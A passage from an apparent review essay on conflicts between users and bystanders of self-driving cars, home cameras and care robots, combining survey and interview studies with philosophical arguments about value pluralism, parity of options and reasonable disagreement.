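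However, the gap between the roles narrowed substantially in only two of the four experiments. Participants in those two were mostly students, with an average age of about 25, and the effect of being a passenger rather than a pedestrian fell by more than half as the number of lives at stake rose from one to ten (effect sizes went from 0.19 to 0.08 and from 0.13 to 0.06). In the other two, participants came from an online panel and were nearly 50 on average, and the gap hardly shrank (from 0.12 to 0.11 and from 0.13 to 0.12). Mayer and colleagues stress the agreement between the roles when many lives are at stake, but among these older participants, larger numbers shifted the views of passengers and pedestrians in the same direction without bringing them much closer together.

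In a second study by Kallioinen and colleagues, 368 people watched short animations online in which a car could endanger its occupant to spare between one and four pedestrians. People in all roles largely agreed about self-driving cars, and became more willing to endanger the occupant once there were two pedestrians. They disagreed about human drivers, as those in the pedestrian role mostly wanted a driver to risk her life for a single pedestrian, while observers became clearly more willing to endanger her only when there were four. This difference between self-driving cars and human drivers needs replication, because it depends on a complicated interaction (p = 0.029) and role had no significant overall effect.

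The observers' answers in these experiments also help to interpret the Moral Machine, whose visitors judged crashes from outside. In Frank's online studies, observers answered much like passengers. The researchers suggest this is because most participants often used cars, and warn that surveys of the public may underrepresent the pedestrian's view. In Mayer's experiments, observers' answers were closer to the pedestrians' when there were more pedestrians, and much closer to the passengers' in one of the two experiments with more passengers. This looks more like counting lives than a general bias towards those in the car.

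### Whether people hide their self-interest

People may say they would die for five strangers because the alternative sounds selfish. Mayer and colleagues tested this in a fifth experiment with 1,380 people, all in the role of the pedestrian. Participants judged whether the car should sacrifice its five passengers to save the pedestrian. One group answered directly. The others saw the statement that it should, paired with a harmless one such as "I was born in November or December", and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two, as opposed to both or neither.

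Such an answer doesn't reveal an individual's view, but researchers can estimate what share of the group holds each view. Suppose a share π of people would sacrifice the five passengers and a share p were born in November or December. The share answering "both or neither" is then πp + (1 − π)(1 − p). In Germany p is about 0.158, so if 57% of people give this answer, π is about 40%.

The indirect questions gave an estimate of 40.1%, close to the 41.0% among people asked directly, so there was no sign that people were hiding their self-interest. The method can detect such concealment. In an earlier study of hand washing during the COVID-19 pandemic, 94.5% of people asked directly claimed to wash their hands properly, but the indirect estimate was 78.1%. The experiment did not test what people would do in front of a real car or whether passengers are equally frank.

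The experiment also shows how much people disagree when they all have the same thing to lose. Everyone imagined being the same pedestrian, yet about 40% wanted the car to save the pedestrian and 60% wanted it to save the five passengers. Some of this disagreement may be inconsistency, since people often change their answers to hard moral questions, but much of it probably reflects different values. The 40% are not necessarily all selfish. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving holds that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved, and a pedestrian who accepts this principle would give the same answer as one who only wants to live.

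### Showing people both positions

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik argue in *Autonomous Vehicles* that the social dilemma arises because Bonnefon's participants were shown only the passenger's perspective. Anyone who buys a car will also be a pedestrian at times. In three experiments with 300 people each, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to read that they were the sole passenger of a car about to hit ten pedestrians. Others read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians.

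In the first experiment, participants divided £50,000 between a car that would swerve and kill its passenger and one that would stay on course and kill the pedestrians. Those who saw the dilemma only from the passenger's perspective spent an average of £10,040 less on the swerving car than on the other. Those who saw it from both perspectives spent £30,027 more on the swerving car, or about £40,000 of the £50,000. The second experiment had similar results. In the third, seeing both perspectives also made people more willing to buy and ride in the swerving car, even with a relative on board.

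The first two experiments also test self-interest more cleanly than the purchase questions of Bonnefon and colleagues. Some participants read the passenger-only story about a stranger instead of themselves. In the first experiment, they spent £10,640 more on the car that swerves, while people who read about themselves spent £10,040 less. The researchers assigned the stories at random, so the difference of about £20,700 comes from whose life was at risk.

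Martin and colleagues conclude that people who consider both the passenger's and the pedestrians' positions buy the car they consider moral. They attribute this to impartiality, reasoning that participants had even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian. But the story gave no odds and had one passenger and ten pedestrians. A reader who thought she was equally likely to be any of the eleven would have a 1 in 11 chance of dying if the car swerved and a 10 in 11 chance if it stayed on course. She could therefore choose the swerving car purely out of self-interest. The experiments cannot show whether people set their interests aside or had different interests once they might be pedestrians.

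The second explanation would also limit what the finding means for car sales. A woman who buys a car that sacrifices its passenger takes on a risk whenever she rides in it, but the purchase barely protects her when she is walking, because any car that hits her will usually be someone else's. Reminding her that she is also a pedestrian gives her a good reason to want everyone else's car to spare pedestrians. Participants in Bonnefon's fourth study already had that preference and still wanted a different car for themselves.

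Even so, the experiments are fairly good evidence that much of the disagreement between passengers and pedestrians is a conflict of interests. When people did not know which position they would be in, most preferred the same car. However, showing people both sides changed their moral judgements as well as their spending. On average, they rated the car that swerves 1.2 points more moral than the other when they saw only the passenger's side, and 5.0 points more moral when they saw both. So a person's position seems to affect what she considers right, and researchers cannot simply treat her moral judgement as a measure of her values and her purchase as a measure of her interests. Some disagreement also remained among people who saw both sides of a story about themselves, with a standard deviation of about £24,000 in the spending difference.

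### Imagined roles and real ones

Like the Moral Machine, these experiments used imagined crashes with mostly certain outcomes, whereas a real buyer weighs small and uncertain risks against the price of the car. Mayer and colleagues think their results may still apply to decisions people make calmly in advance, such as which car to buy, but Kallioinen and colleagues say that answers to simplified dilemmas should not be the basis for legal or ethical rules. Most participants were from Germany, Denmark, the United States and similar countries, so the effect of the role could differ elsewhere.

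Random assignment gives users and bystanders the same values on average, but the values of real users and bystanders may differ. If people who care little about privacy are more likely to buy home cameras, camera owners will disagree with their visitors partly over values, and an experiment with random roles would miss that part of the disagreement.

People also switch between the roles of user and bystander more often on the road than in a home. Most passengers are pedestrians at other times, so they have some self-interested reason to want cars that spare pedestrians. The care worker who washes the older man in his flat has less reason to accept the robot's camera, unless she expects to need such a robot herself when she is old.

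## Studies of homes, care settings and public places

The role experiments could assign positions at random because the positions had no real consequences. To study conflicts that put people's jobs, visas or marriages at risk, researchers have to interview or observe people who already live and work around the devices. These studies lack random assignment, and most have small samples, but they can show how a dispute starts and who gives way.

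### The person who installs the devices

Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, studied homes where several people share smart devices. The person who installed the devices is usually the one in control. He, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, summarise earlier research as showing that whoever installs a device generally sets the terms of its use.

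*We Just Use What They Give Us* combined an online survey with hour-long interviews. It distinguishes "pilot users", who bring new functions into a home, from "passenger users", who live with them. Many shared households had one of each. The homes reflected the pilots' values, and passengers found it harder to fit the devices into their daily lives. A passenger who asks the kitchen speaker for the weather is a direct user, but she may have no more say than a guest over what it records.

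Some of this control comes from the software. One participant in *Control in Context* (2026) reported that his wife cannot change routines he adds in one manufacturer's app. In other homes it comes from custom. A participant in the study by He and colleagues said that her father had bought the family's cameras and kept the only administrator account because he saw himself as the head of the household. A manufacturer could solve the first problem by giving every adult an account, but that would probably not help the daughter, whose father could decline to set one up for her.

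*You, Me, and IoT* (2020) reports interviews with 13 people in shared American households about both the conflicts and the benefits that connected devices had brought to their relationships. Asking about both matters because the same camera can reassure one family member and irritate another, and interviews about conflict alone would mostly record the irritation.

### Cameras in a home that is also a workplace

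Nannies, cleaners and carers are less able to object than a spouse. He and colleagues interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK, all of whom worked in homes with AI-driven cameras or speakers and had such devices in their own homes. All 18 were worried about their employers' cameras. One live-in nanny described a previous job with cameras throughout the house, including in her bedroom, which her contract had not mentioned. She had seen a colleague get slapped after the employer caught the colleague on camera using a phone, so when the employer demanded the nanny's phone, she handed it over at once.

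Workers also worried about software that interprets the pictures. Some cameras detect a baby's crying, and live-in workers feared that employers would use the alerts to judge how quickly they responded. One worker was holding a crying baby when the camera turned to face her. She had also found a previous worker's name still stored in an employer's system, and wondered how long her own data would remain there.

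Many of the workers also saw advantages in the cameras. One said that footage could settle a disagreement between her and a child about what had happened. Another worked for a government official with bodyguards and more than 20 cameras, and felt "100% secure". Many of the workers' requests were about the terms of filming, including a break area without cameras, an explanation of what the employer was monitoring and why, and deletion of the recordings when they left. An employer could grant all of this and still watch the nursery, so at least part of the conflict is between interests that the two sides could negotiate.

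According to He and colleagues, a study by Abu-Salma and colleagues found that domestic workers were generally comfortable with smart speakers and televisions but uneasy about indoor cameras, while employers put household safety above the workers' privacy. Bernd and colleagues found that nannies often had little control over the devices that recorded them. Choe and colleagues found that owners were more reluctant to tell domestic workers about their devices than to tell family or friends, and workers cannot negotiate over devices they don't know about.

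He and colleagues did not interview employers or agencies, or inspect any devices, so their account of each household is one-sided. They recruited through Facebook groups and university mailing lists, which may have attracted people with a grievance. They stopped interviewing soon after interviews no longer produced new themes. This is decent evidence that they captured most of the experiences of workers like these, but it doesn't show how common each experience is. They also cite a finding that over 44% of domestic workers in the UK report privacy problems at work, but that figure doesn't isolate the problems that smart devices cause.

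The same 18 people were often the owners in their own homes. One family had used its camera footage to prove to a delivery company that a parcel had been left in heavy rain. The courier presumably had no more say in the filming than a nanny does. Other participants told visitors about their cameras or pointed the cameras away from neighbours. Perhaps their experience at work had made them more considerate, though He and colleagues caution that participants may have wanted to appear responsible. These participants had actually been in both positions, whereas people in the role experiments only imagined changing places.

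### A privacy law that stops at the front door

Power is more unequal in Jordan, where most domestic workers are migrant women. Under the kafala sponsorship system, they cannot resign, change employers or leave the country without their employer's written approval. In *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026) compared 30 interviews from 2022 with 28 from 2025, 16 of them with people from the first round. The participants included employers, domestic workers, regulators, labour law experts and activists.

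Between the two rounds, in 2023, Jordan passed a data protection law, but it is unclear how the law applies inside private homes. Albayaydh and colleagues found that the law made people more aware of privacy, but that households also began to defend their cameras as legal rather than as necessary for security. The researchers call this a "compliance paradox", because a law meant to protect people's data gave employers a new justification for collecting it.

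The interviews are fairly good evidence of how the justifications changed, since justifications are things people say. They are weaker evidence that the law caused closer monitoring, because the technology also changed in those three years and 12 of the 28 people in the second round were new. Still, the employers' reasoning shows the practical danger of treating whatever the law permits as a matter of the owner's preference. An employer can now answer a worker's objection to the camera by saying that the law permits it, although the objection is as strong as it was before 2023.

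### Whose interests come first in care

Care robots make it harder to separate users from bystanders, because the person receiving care, the care staff and the managers who buy the robot may all use it for different purposes. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 248 publications found through database searches in early 2023. It grouped the ethical opportunities and hazards by whom they affect: care recipients, care providers and facilities, or society and the health system.

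Many uses of robots in care could benefit one group and harm another. A robot that records how staff work helps a manager check their performance but intrudes on their privacy. Residents may also lose confidence in carers who are being monitored, which can damage the relationship between them. But a resident may prefer a robot's help in the bathroom to a person's, and a carer may be glad to hand over that task.

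Leineweber and colleagues list two questions, among others, that the literature leaves unsettled: "Whose interests regarding social robot usage should be prioritized?" and whether a robot may ever act without consent to protect someone. They did not try to answer either, since they aimed to describe the debate. They warn that much of the debate consists of "speculative hope and fear" with little empirical support. The review therefore shows which conflicts scholars think could arise, but a care home could not use a count of publications to predict which ones to expect.

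### One word with two meanings

*From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (Landuyt, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, is a case study conducted in the Netherlands and Belgium. It describes a small robotics company's work on how a wheeled robot should move among people in hospitals and care homes. The 19 stakeholders, who were engineers and care staff, used the same words for what they wanted from the robot but meant different things by them.

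| Value | What care staff meant | What engineers meant |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Reading a patient's body language | Sensors that detect people and obstacles |
| Responsibility | Taking work off the staff | Liability when something goes wrong |
| Competence | People trust the robot and walk along with it | The robot completes its task |
| Responsiveness | The patient feels heard | A light or click confirms a command |
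| Reciprocity | Contact as part of care, such as a shared coffee | A pleasant extra |
| Justice | Not excluding older people who struggle with technology | A general solution for everyone |

Such a disagreement is easy to miss. If a project team votes to make the robot responsive, everyone may agree, and the nurses will discover only later that "responsive" meant a light. A questionnaire that asks people to rank values by name would have the same weakness.

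The contrast may be less sharp than the table suggests. Landuyt formally interviewed only four engineers, for 45 to 60 minutes each, and learned the care staff's views by observing other people's interviews and asking questions while the robot was in use. Some of the difference may also come from the different topics, because the engineers described how they develop a product while the nurses described their day.

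Landuyt then asked 20 people to compare two robot navigation programs in three scenes. The standard program kept the robot on its path and reacted late, while the experimental one swerved early to let people pass. In a busy hallway and a narrow passage, people from the hospital strongly preferred the standard program because it was predictable, and often found the experimental one erratic. People from the care home preferred the robot that gave way, and felt that the one that stopped and waited was ignoring the residents. In an emergency, both groups overwhelmingly chose the experimental program because it cleared the space faster.

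This need not be a conflict of values. People who work in hospitals and care homes may all want a robot that doesn't get in people's way, but may need it to behave differently in each place. Hospital staff in a hurry can step around a robot if they know where it is going, whereas a care home resident with a walking frame or dementia may not be able to. The result counts against giving a robot the same movements everywhere, but it mostly reflects what staff think, because only two of the 20 people represented users or support groups. Landuyt recommends separate robot settings for hospitals and care homes, though the thesis is inconsistent about which robot should keep more distance from people.

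The experimental program's code also contained an ethical choice made by an earlier programmer from outside the project, who had fixed the reward for keeping to a consistent passing side at 11 and for progress towards the goal at 2. Landuyt interprets this as valuing politeness 5.5 times as much as efficiency. That comparison is too precise, because the two numbers multiply quantities measured in different units. But the numbers did help determine how readily the robot gave way, and an engineer could change them only by editing the source code.

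### Listing stakeholders and their values

Value sensitive design is a way for designers to look for such problems before they deploy a robot. They define the stakeholders and values at issue (conceptual investigation), question and observe the people concerned (empirical investigation), and examine or build the device (technical investigation). *Towards a Wave Approach for Value Sensitive Design in Social Robotics* (Schmiedel, Zhong and Eyssel, 2023) arranges these investigations into three stages, in which designers first identify values, then build them into the robot, then test the result with the same stakeholder groups.

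Schmiedel and colleagues give an example from healthcare, where patients may care most about compassion while staff emphasise collaboration or efficiency. They want designers to resolve such tensions before building anything. They also distinguish three reasons why a robot might fail its test: the designers chose the wrong values, turned the right values into the wrong requirements, or implemented the right requirements badly. The Delft engineers who understood responsiveness as a click would have made the second mistake.

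The method makes it harder to forget the care worker or the courier, because designers list them at the start. It is less helpful after that, because Schmiedel and colleagues say that designers should resolve the tensions but give no rule for doing so. A company that sells to care homes has an obvious reason to favour the managers who sign the contract.

### Judging a flow of information by its setting

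Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, offers a more definite test for disputes about recording. A flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting. Describing a flow means specifying who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. For example, it is proper for a patient to tell her doctor about an illness in confidence. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the information is the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed, and the flow breaks the norms of medicine.

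In the older man's flat, the monitoring robot sends his daughter a clip of the care worker at the bathroom door because its software has detected a fall. The clip contains information about both the care worker and the father, and the daughter receives it on the understanding that she will use it to decide whether he needs help. Most people would probably accept this if he is lying on the floor. If she forwards the clip to the agency to complain that the care worker was slow, the recipient and the purpose have changed, and the care worker can object to that without objecting to fall detection. The robot could allow the first use and limit the second by, for instance, deleting each clip after an hour or blurring everyone except the father.

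Frik, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Who Cares?*, used the theory to design a survey of 761 people in the US. Participants judged short descriptions of how data about a bystander might flow in four situations: domestic work, shared housing, an overnight visit to a friend and an Airbnb rental. Their judgements depended most on who received the data and for what purpose. Participants found it more acceptable to share a log of someone's interactions with a device than to share audio or video. Those in the bystander role and those in the owner role favoured different protections.

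Participants found it less acceptable to share data from smart speakers than from cameras, while the domestic workers were comfortable with speakers and uneasy about cameras. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the first is about sharing a device's data and the second is about being around the device. A nanny may not mind a speaker in the kitchen but still object strongly if somebody shares its recordings.

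Contextual integrity is harder to apply when people disagree about what the setting is. In *Smart Home Bystanders*, Bernd, Frik and colleagues (2019) ask whether the norms of the home, of commerce or of the internet apply to a smart home, and point out that one home can contain several contexts. The theory can be used to pinpoint where the father and the care worker disagree about the flat, but not to decide who is right until someone has chosen between the norms of a home and those of a workplace.

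Established norms can also be unjust. In a Jordanian household where everyone expects the employer to watch the maid, the camera largely fits the norms. Nissenbaum allows for this, since she would also ask whether the norms serve the purposes of the setting and wider moral and political values. That answer is reasonable, but it brings back the disagreements about values that the appeal to norms seemed to avoid.

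### Why silence is poor evidence of consent

Yao, Basdeo and colleagues, in *Privacy perceptions and designs of bystanders in smart homes*, studied the views and design ideas of people who neither own nor mainly use the devices around them. Asking these bystanders for permission is less simple than it looks, because they may not know that a device is present or recording. *How to Respect Bystanders' Privacy in Smart Homes* (2024) notes that guests are often unaware that a home contains such devices. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, point out that a robot may close its eyes, suggesting that it has stopped watching, while cameras elsewhere on its body keep filming.

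Shared rooms create another difficulty, because one person's agreement doesn't cover the others. *Privacy*, on the website HRI Value Compass, gives the example of robots that let someone remotely view the common areas of a care home. Participants in its focus groups doubted whether nursing home patients could give informed consent, since some may not understand what the robot collects. If one visitor's refusal is enough to switch the camera off, that visitor decides for everyone. Otherwise, a visitor who objects has no real choice but to leave.

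Telling people how a social robot works may not be enough, because Berzuk and colleagues argue that these robots trigger instincts that are hard to resist even with that knowledge. In one experiment they cite, a robot that drew on people's cultural background got them to help it for nearly 30% longer. Their argument is mainly about users, but a bystander who meets the robot for two minutes has even less chance to learn what it is doing.

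Domestic workers may understand a camera well and still be unable to object to it. Several of those whom He and colleagues interviewed felt unable to refuse jobs with intrusive surveillance because they feared losing their income or visa, or that an agency would blacklist them. The researchers conclude that the workers' consent was "largely nominal".

A nanny's silence about a camera is much weaker evidence of agreement if she depends on the job and is afraid to object. Suppose that half of all nannies object to a camera, and that those who don't object say nothing. If 90% of the objectors speak up, only about 9% of the silent nannies object, and an employer can reasonably take silence for agreement. If fear keeps 90% of the objectors quiet, about 47% of the silent nannies object. The employer has learned almost nothing from the silence, since 50% of all nannies object. A signature on a contract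 is hardly better evidence if refusing to sign means losing the job.

The same applies to people who depend on a carer. An older man who relies on his daughter may accept her robot because he fears she will otherwise move him into a care home. However, not every silent person secretly objects, as the workers who valued the footage show.

Protections that don't depend on anyone complaining are therefore more promising than asking for consent. A camera that cannot film the staff bedroom protects a nanny who is afraid to complain, and so does software that deletes a worker's data when her job ends. Bernd (2023), in *Designing for Privacy Needs of Bystanders in Smart Homes*, notes that proposals to protect bystanders can make devices less useful to their owners and to other people. Manufacturers would have to accept this loss of usefulness for the sake of people who are not their customers. *Foregrounding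 Bystanders as Stakeholders in Smart Home Product Design* similarly notes that bystanders' privacy depends on social norms and on whether product teams choose to offer them any options.

### Streets and pavements

EU data protection law limits what an owner can decide alone. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, installed a camera under the eaves of his house after people had repeatedly broken his windows. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. In 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the filming was not a "purely personal or household activity", which the law exempts. Ryneš therefore had to justify filming people who walked past, though the court said that the law could take account of an owner's interest in protecting his property and family. The case did not address robots that film care workers indoors.

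Camera glasses are harder to police because the wearer carries the camera into streets, shops and other people's homes. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses show a small light while they record, but it warns passers-by only if they notice it and know what it means.

Delivery robots cause a conflict over space rather than information. In 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, reported that a delivery robot had blocked the kerb ramp she needed to get off a busy road. The university paused its trial of the robots. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a robot stopped where it merely annoys most pedestrians can endanger a disabled one. Contextual integrity doesn't help here because the harm doesn't come from a flow of information, and an operator cannot ask everyone on the pavement for consent. Listing wheelchair users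 as indirect stakeholders would have been more useful, since making the robot wait a few metres back from the ramp would barely inconvenience the person who ordered lunch.

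## Philosophical arguments from disagreement to plural values

Engineers who doubt that one configuration can suit everyone often argue from value pluralism. Pluralism is only one of several conclusions people draw from disagreement, and these conclusions have different consequences for design.

### Four claims about disagreement

The daughter thinks the monitoring robot in the older man's flat should film at the bathroom door, and the care worker thinks it shouldn't. Their disagreement is a fact about the two women that a survey could establish.

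Value pluralism is the view that there is more than one basic value. Safety and privacy, for example, might both be basic, so that neither matters merely as a means to something more basic. This could be true even if everyone in the flat agreed about the camera, since they would still lose some privacy by protecting safety, or some safety by protecting privacy. Value monism is the view that there is only one basic value, such as happiness, and that safety and privacy matter because they contribute to it. Monists can disagree with each other too, for instance about how unhappy a camera makes people.

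Relativism is the view that moral truth depends on the group. If the daughter's community approves of filming carers and the care worker's does not, a relativist would say that each woman is right by her own community's standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) stresses that pluralism does not entail relativism. A pluralist can think that everyone has reason to care about both safety and privacy, and that filming the care worker for fun would be wrong anywhere. Isaiah Berlin, the political philosopher most closely associated with pluralism, compared relativism to one person preferring coffee and another preferring champagne, with nothing more to discuss. Relativism is little help to a designer when people from several groups share a room with the same robot.

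Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral view is right. There may be one correct answer about whether a robot should film, even if nobody has found it yet. Some philosophers think an uncertain person should weigh each view by how likely it is to be true. Suppose a designer is 60% confident that filming is right and does 1 unit of good, and 40% confident that it is wrong and does 5 units of harm. The expected value of filming is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, so by this method the robot should keep its camera off even though the designer thinks filming is probably right. The calculation makes sense only if the units of good and harm are comparable across the two views, and they may not be.

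These ideas are easy to confuse. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes debates about AI safety as involving "normative uncertainty", then treats the problem as one of vagueness. The difference matters in practice because moral uncertainty might shrink as people learn more, but a conflict between two basic values would remain even if everyone knew everything.

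### The case for several basic values

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin argued that goods such as liberty and equality can conflict even in a well-run society, so people must choose between them and lose something. He also thought monism, the belief that all good things fit together, was dangerous, because rulers who think they know how to achieve that harmony can justify almost any sacrifice for it. This danger is a good reason to distrust confident monists, but it doesn't show that monism is false, since a true belief can also be dangerous.

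W. D. Ross gave a more direct argument in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He held that people have several basic duties, including keeping promises, repairing wrongs they have done, showing gratitude and not harming others. He called them prima facie duties, each of which counts unless a weightier duty overrides it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend but stops to help accident victims does the right thing, but she still owes the friend something, such as an explanation or another meeting. Ross thought no formula ranks these duties, so people have to judge each case.

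Bernard Williams, in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), explained why a duty can remain after someone decides to override it. A man who believes both that his train leaves at nine and that it leaves at ten drops one belief when he finds out the truth, and has no reason to miss it. But when he has to choose between two things he ought to do, acting on one does not show that the other was a mistake, and he may reasonably regret what he left undone. Philosophers call what is left over the moral remainder or residue.

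*Moral craft* (Parker, 2025) describes an invented case of conflict between a user and a bystander. Rachel wants a genetic test for breast cancer risk. Her identical twin, Michelle, is adamant that she doesn't want to know her own risk, which Rachel's result would also reveal. Parker says that the health systems he knows would give Rachel the test. Even if they would be right to do so, the clinic has a reason to help Michelle avoid the result, and to regret it if she finds out.

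Williams and the philosopher Michael Stocker used such regret to argue for pluralism. Someone who takes ten pounds instead of five has nothing to regret, because the ten pounds can do everything the five could. They reasoned that if a person can reasonably regret a choice she knows was best, the option she gave up must have contained a different kind of good.

### How a monist can explain regret

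Hurka (1996) replies that regret can be reasonable even when the lost good is of the same kind as the chosen one, as long as it is a different instance. Suppose pleasure is the only basic value and a machine can give either ten units to its user or five to a bystander. It should give the ten to the user, but these don't include the five the bystander would have received. Anyone who cares about pleasure has some reason to wish she had received them. Hurka thinks people should regret a lost good in proportion to its value, just as it made sense to want it to some degree before the choice.

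Stocker answers in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service that regret is reasonable in such a case only if there are several values. He would count the user's pleasure and the bystander's pleasure as different kinds of good. Hurka objects that this makes the argument circular, because any theory that allows regret then counts as pluralist. Hooker (1996) considers Hurka's case conclusive, and seems to be right on this narrow point. Hurka has no stake in monism, since he is a moderate pluralist, as a commentator in the same review service notes.

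Monists can also explain why people limit how much of one good they will trade for another. The first fall sensor in a flat may add a great deal to the resident's well-being and the sixth almost nothing, so the resident can sensibly give up some privacy for the first and none for the sixth. This explanation requires only that each extra unit of safety contributes less than the last to the one basic value.

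But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Hurka's account leaves out part of what Williams and Stocker meant. If only the amount of pleasure matters morally, the bystander's loss is sad but not a moral loss. The gap is clearer in Ross's example, where the friend left waiting is owed an apology because of the promise, whether or not an apology would make anyone happier. A monist could say that feeling such obligations is a useful habit because it keeps people trustworthy, but this seems to be the wrong reason for apologising. So obligations to particular people are somewhat better evidence for pluralism than regret alone, which is weak evidence.

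The dispute between monists and pluralists has limited consequences for designers, because many monists distinguish what makes an action right from the best method of deciding what to do. A monist who thinks that only happiness matters could still give a robot separate rules for safety, consent and privacy, because the robot cannot measure happiness reliably.

### Options that are on a par

Autili and colleagues say that the values at stake are often incommensurable, but people may still be able to compare the options. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, calls two things incomparable only when no relation such as "better than" or "equally good" holds between them. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet the achievement clearly adds more to a person's well-being. Likewise, one setting for a robot could be clearly better than another even if nobody can measure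 privacy and safety in the same unit.

Suppose the resident faces a harder choice, between a camera that detects falls quickly and floor sensors that are slower but more private. He thinks neither is better overall. The manufacturer then improves the camera slightly by making it delete each clip after an hour, but the resident still doesn't think it is better than the sensors. If the original camera and the sensors had been equally good, any improvement to the camera would have made it the better choice. So the original camera was neither better than the sensors, nor worse, nor equally good.

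Chang calls this the small improvement argument and concludes that such options are "on a par". She treats parity as a fourth way for two options to compare. She distinguishes whether two options differ in value from whether that difference favours one of them.

| How the options compare | Does the difference favour one option? | Is the difference greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes |
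| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

An obvious objection is that one option really is better and the resident cannot tell which. Chang replies with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie. People have authority over what tastes better to them, so no hidden fact is left to discover, yet they can still find that adding whipped cream to the pie doesn't settle which tastes better. This reply is convincing for desserts but less so for the camera, because the resident has no such authority over how bad filming is for the care worker. Chang argues that people can be sure enough in moral cases too, but allows that this is harder when more is at stake.

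Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, criticizes another of Chang's arguments, which uses a chain of small changes. Michelangelo was clearly more creative than a hopeless composer. If we improve the composer in tiny steps until he is as good as Mozart, no single step seems big enough to make him and Michelangelo incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Elson thinks this resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap. If "comparable" is vague, many steps that each seem plausible can still lead to a false conclusion.

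A designer might represent hard choices by giving each option a range of scores. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, discusses a rule by the philosopher Joshua Gert under which one option is better only if its whole range lies above the other's. This rule can give the wrong result for small improvements. If the camera's value runs from 10 to 60 and deleting the clips raises it to between 11 and 61, the ranges overlap, so under the rule the improved camera is not better than the original, although it plainly is.

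A single score can't represent parity, because if the robot gives the camera and the sensors the same score, any improvement to the camera breaks the tie. *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2023) points out that a machine would have to learn parity from judgements about pairs of options, because parity, unlike equality, doesn't follow from each option's own features. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) argues that AI agents that optimise several objectives are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options. Listing every option that no other option beats on all counts would not solve the problem, because the list would include easy choices as well as hard ones, such as a choice between a huge gain in safety and a trivial gain in privacy.

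Chang thinks that a person whose options are on a par can commit to one and so give herself a reason to choose it. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots cannot do this, and they doubt that designers or users can reliably do it for them. Even a user's sincere commitment may not be enough when bystanders are involved. The resident can commit himself to living with cameras, but it is hard to see how that gives the care worker a reason to accept being filmed.

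### Reasonable disagreement and shared norms

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked how citizens with lasting religious and moral differences could live under fair institutions. He thought reasonable people would go on disagreeing even after free discussion, because the evidence is complicated, moral concepts are vague, and people's different experiences lead them to weigh considerations differently. This view does not commit him to value pluralism, because two people can disagree reasonably even if one of them is wrong.

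Rawls's solution was an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same political principles for different moral reasons. A Christian might support religious freedom because she believes faith must be voluntary, and an atheist because he believes the state should respect individual choice. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which lasts only until one side is strong enough to break it. In the flat, everyone might agree not to have a camera in the bathroom, the resident because of religious modesty and the care worker because she thinks people deserve dignity at work. But there would be no consensus on a camera in the kitchen if she kept quiet about it because she was afraid of losing her job.

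Rawls's idea gives a reason to doubt that people with different values need different rules, but he was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not household machines. People may also agree on a principle such as respecting privacy and still disagree about whether a robot should wait thirty seconds or ten minutes before sending an alert.

The philosopher Charles Ess looks for a similar kind of agreement between cultures. He argues that societies can share a norm while interpreting and applying it differently, a view he calls ethical pluralism. He takes the idea from Aristotle, who noted that people call a diet, a complexion and a person healthy in different senses that all relate to health. Ess applies this to privacy. People in Western countries have often defended privacy as part of individual autonomy, while its defenders in some Asian countries have put more weight on its benefits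 to the community or to commerce. Both lines of argument can support laws on personal data, though not necessarily the same laws.

Ess's approach avoids both relativism and imposing one culture's practice on everyone. The risk is that people share a value in name only. The Delft engineers and care staff all wanted a responsive robot, but to the engineers this meant a light or a click. The approach works only if the different interpretations of a value have enough in common to rule some practices out.

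Researchers in human-robot interaction also use the term "ethical pluralism", but to mean combining several ethical traditions in one machine. In *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, Wen, Han and Williams add Confucian role ethics to the rule-based Western theories common in their field. In Confucian role ethics, people's obligations come from their roles and relationships, and they should help each other become better people. In one scene, someone asks a robot to keep Alex from finding out about a meeting. The robot refuses because Alex is its friend and good friends don't hide information from each other. Alex is a bystander to the conversation, but the robot's relationship with him limits what it will do for the user.

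Wen and colleagues showed 120 people videos of such refusals. The robot either gave no reason or explained the refusal by the context, its role or both. They conclude that choosing the best explanation requires a detailed understanding of the listener. The study measured trust, people's confidence that they understood the robot and how intelligent it seemed, so it is evidence about how to explain a refusal, but not about whether people from different cultures would agree that the robot should refuse.

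### The argument against a fixed configuration

Autili and colleagues do not set out their argument step by step. A charitable version would be:

1. People have conflicting expectations about how a system should treat them, and these expectations change.
2. Some of the conflicts exist because there are several basic values, which informed and reasonable people weigh differently.
3. So nobody can justify a single weighting of those values to everyone the system affects.
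4. A fixed ethical configuration applies a single weighting to everyone for as long as the system runs.
5. A configuration is appropriate only if someone could justify it to everyone the system affects.
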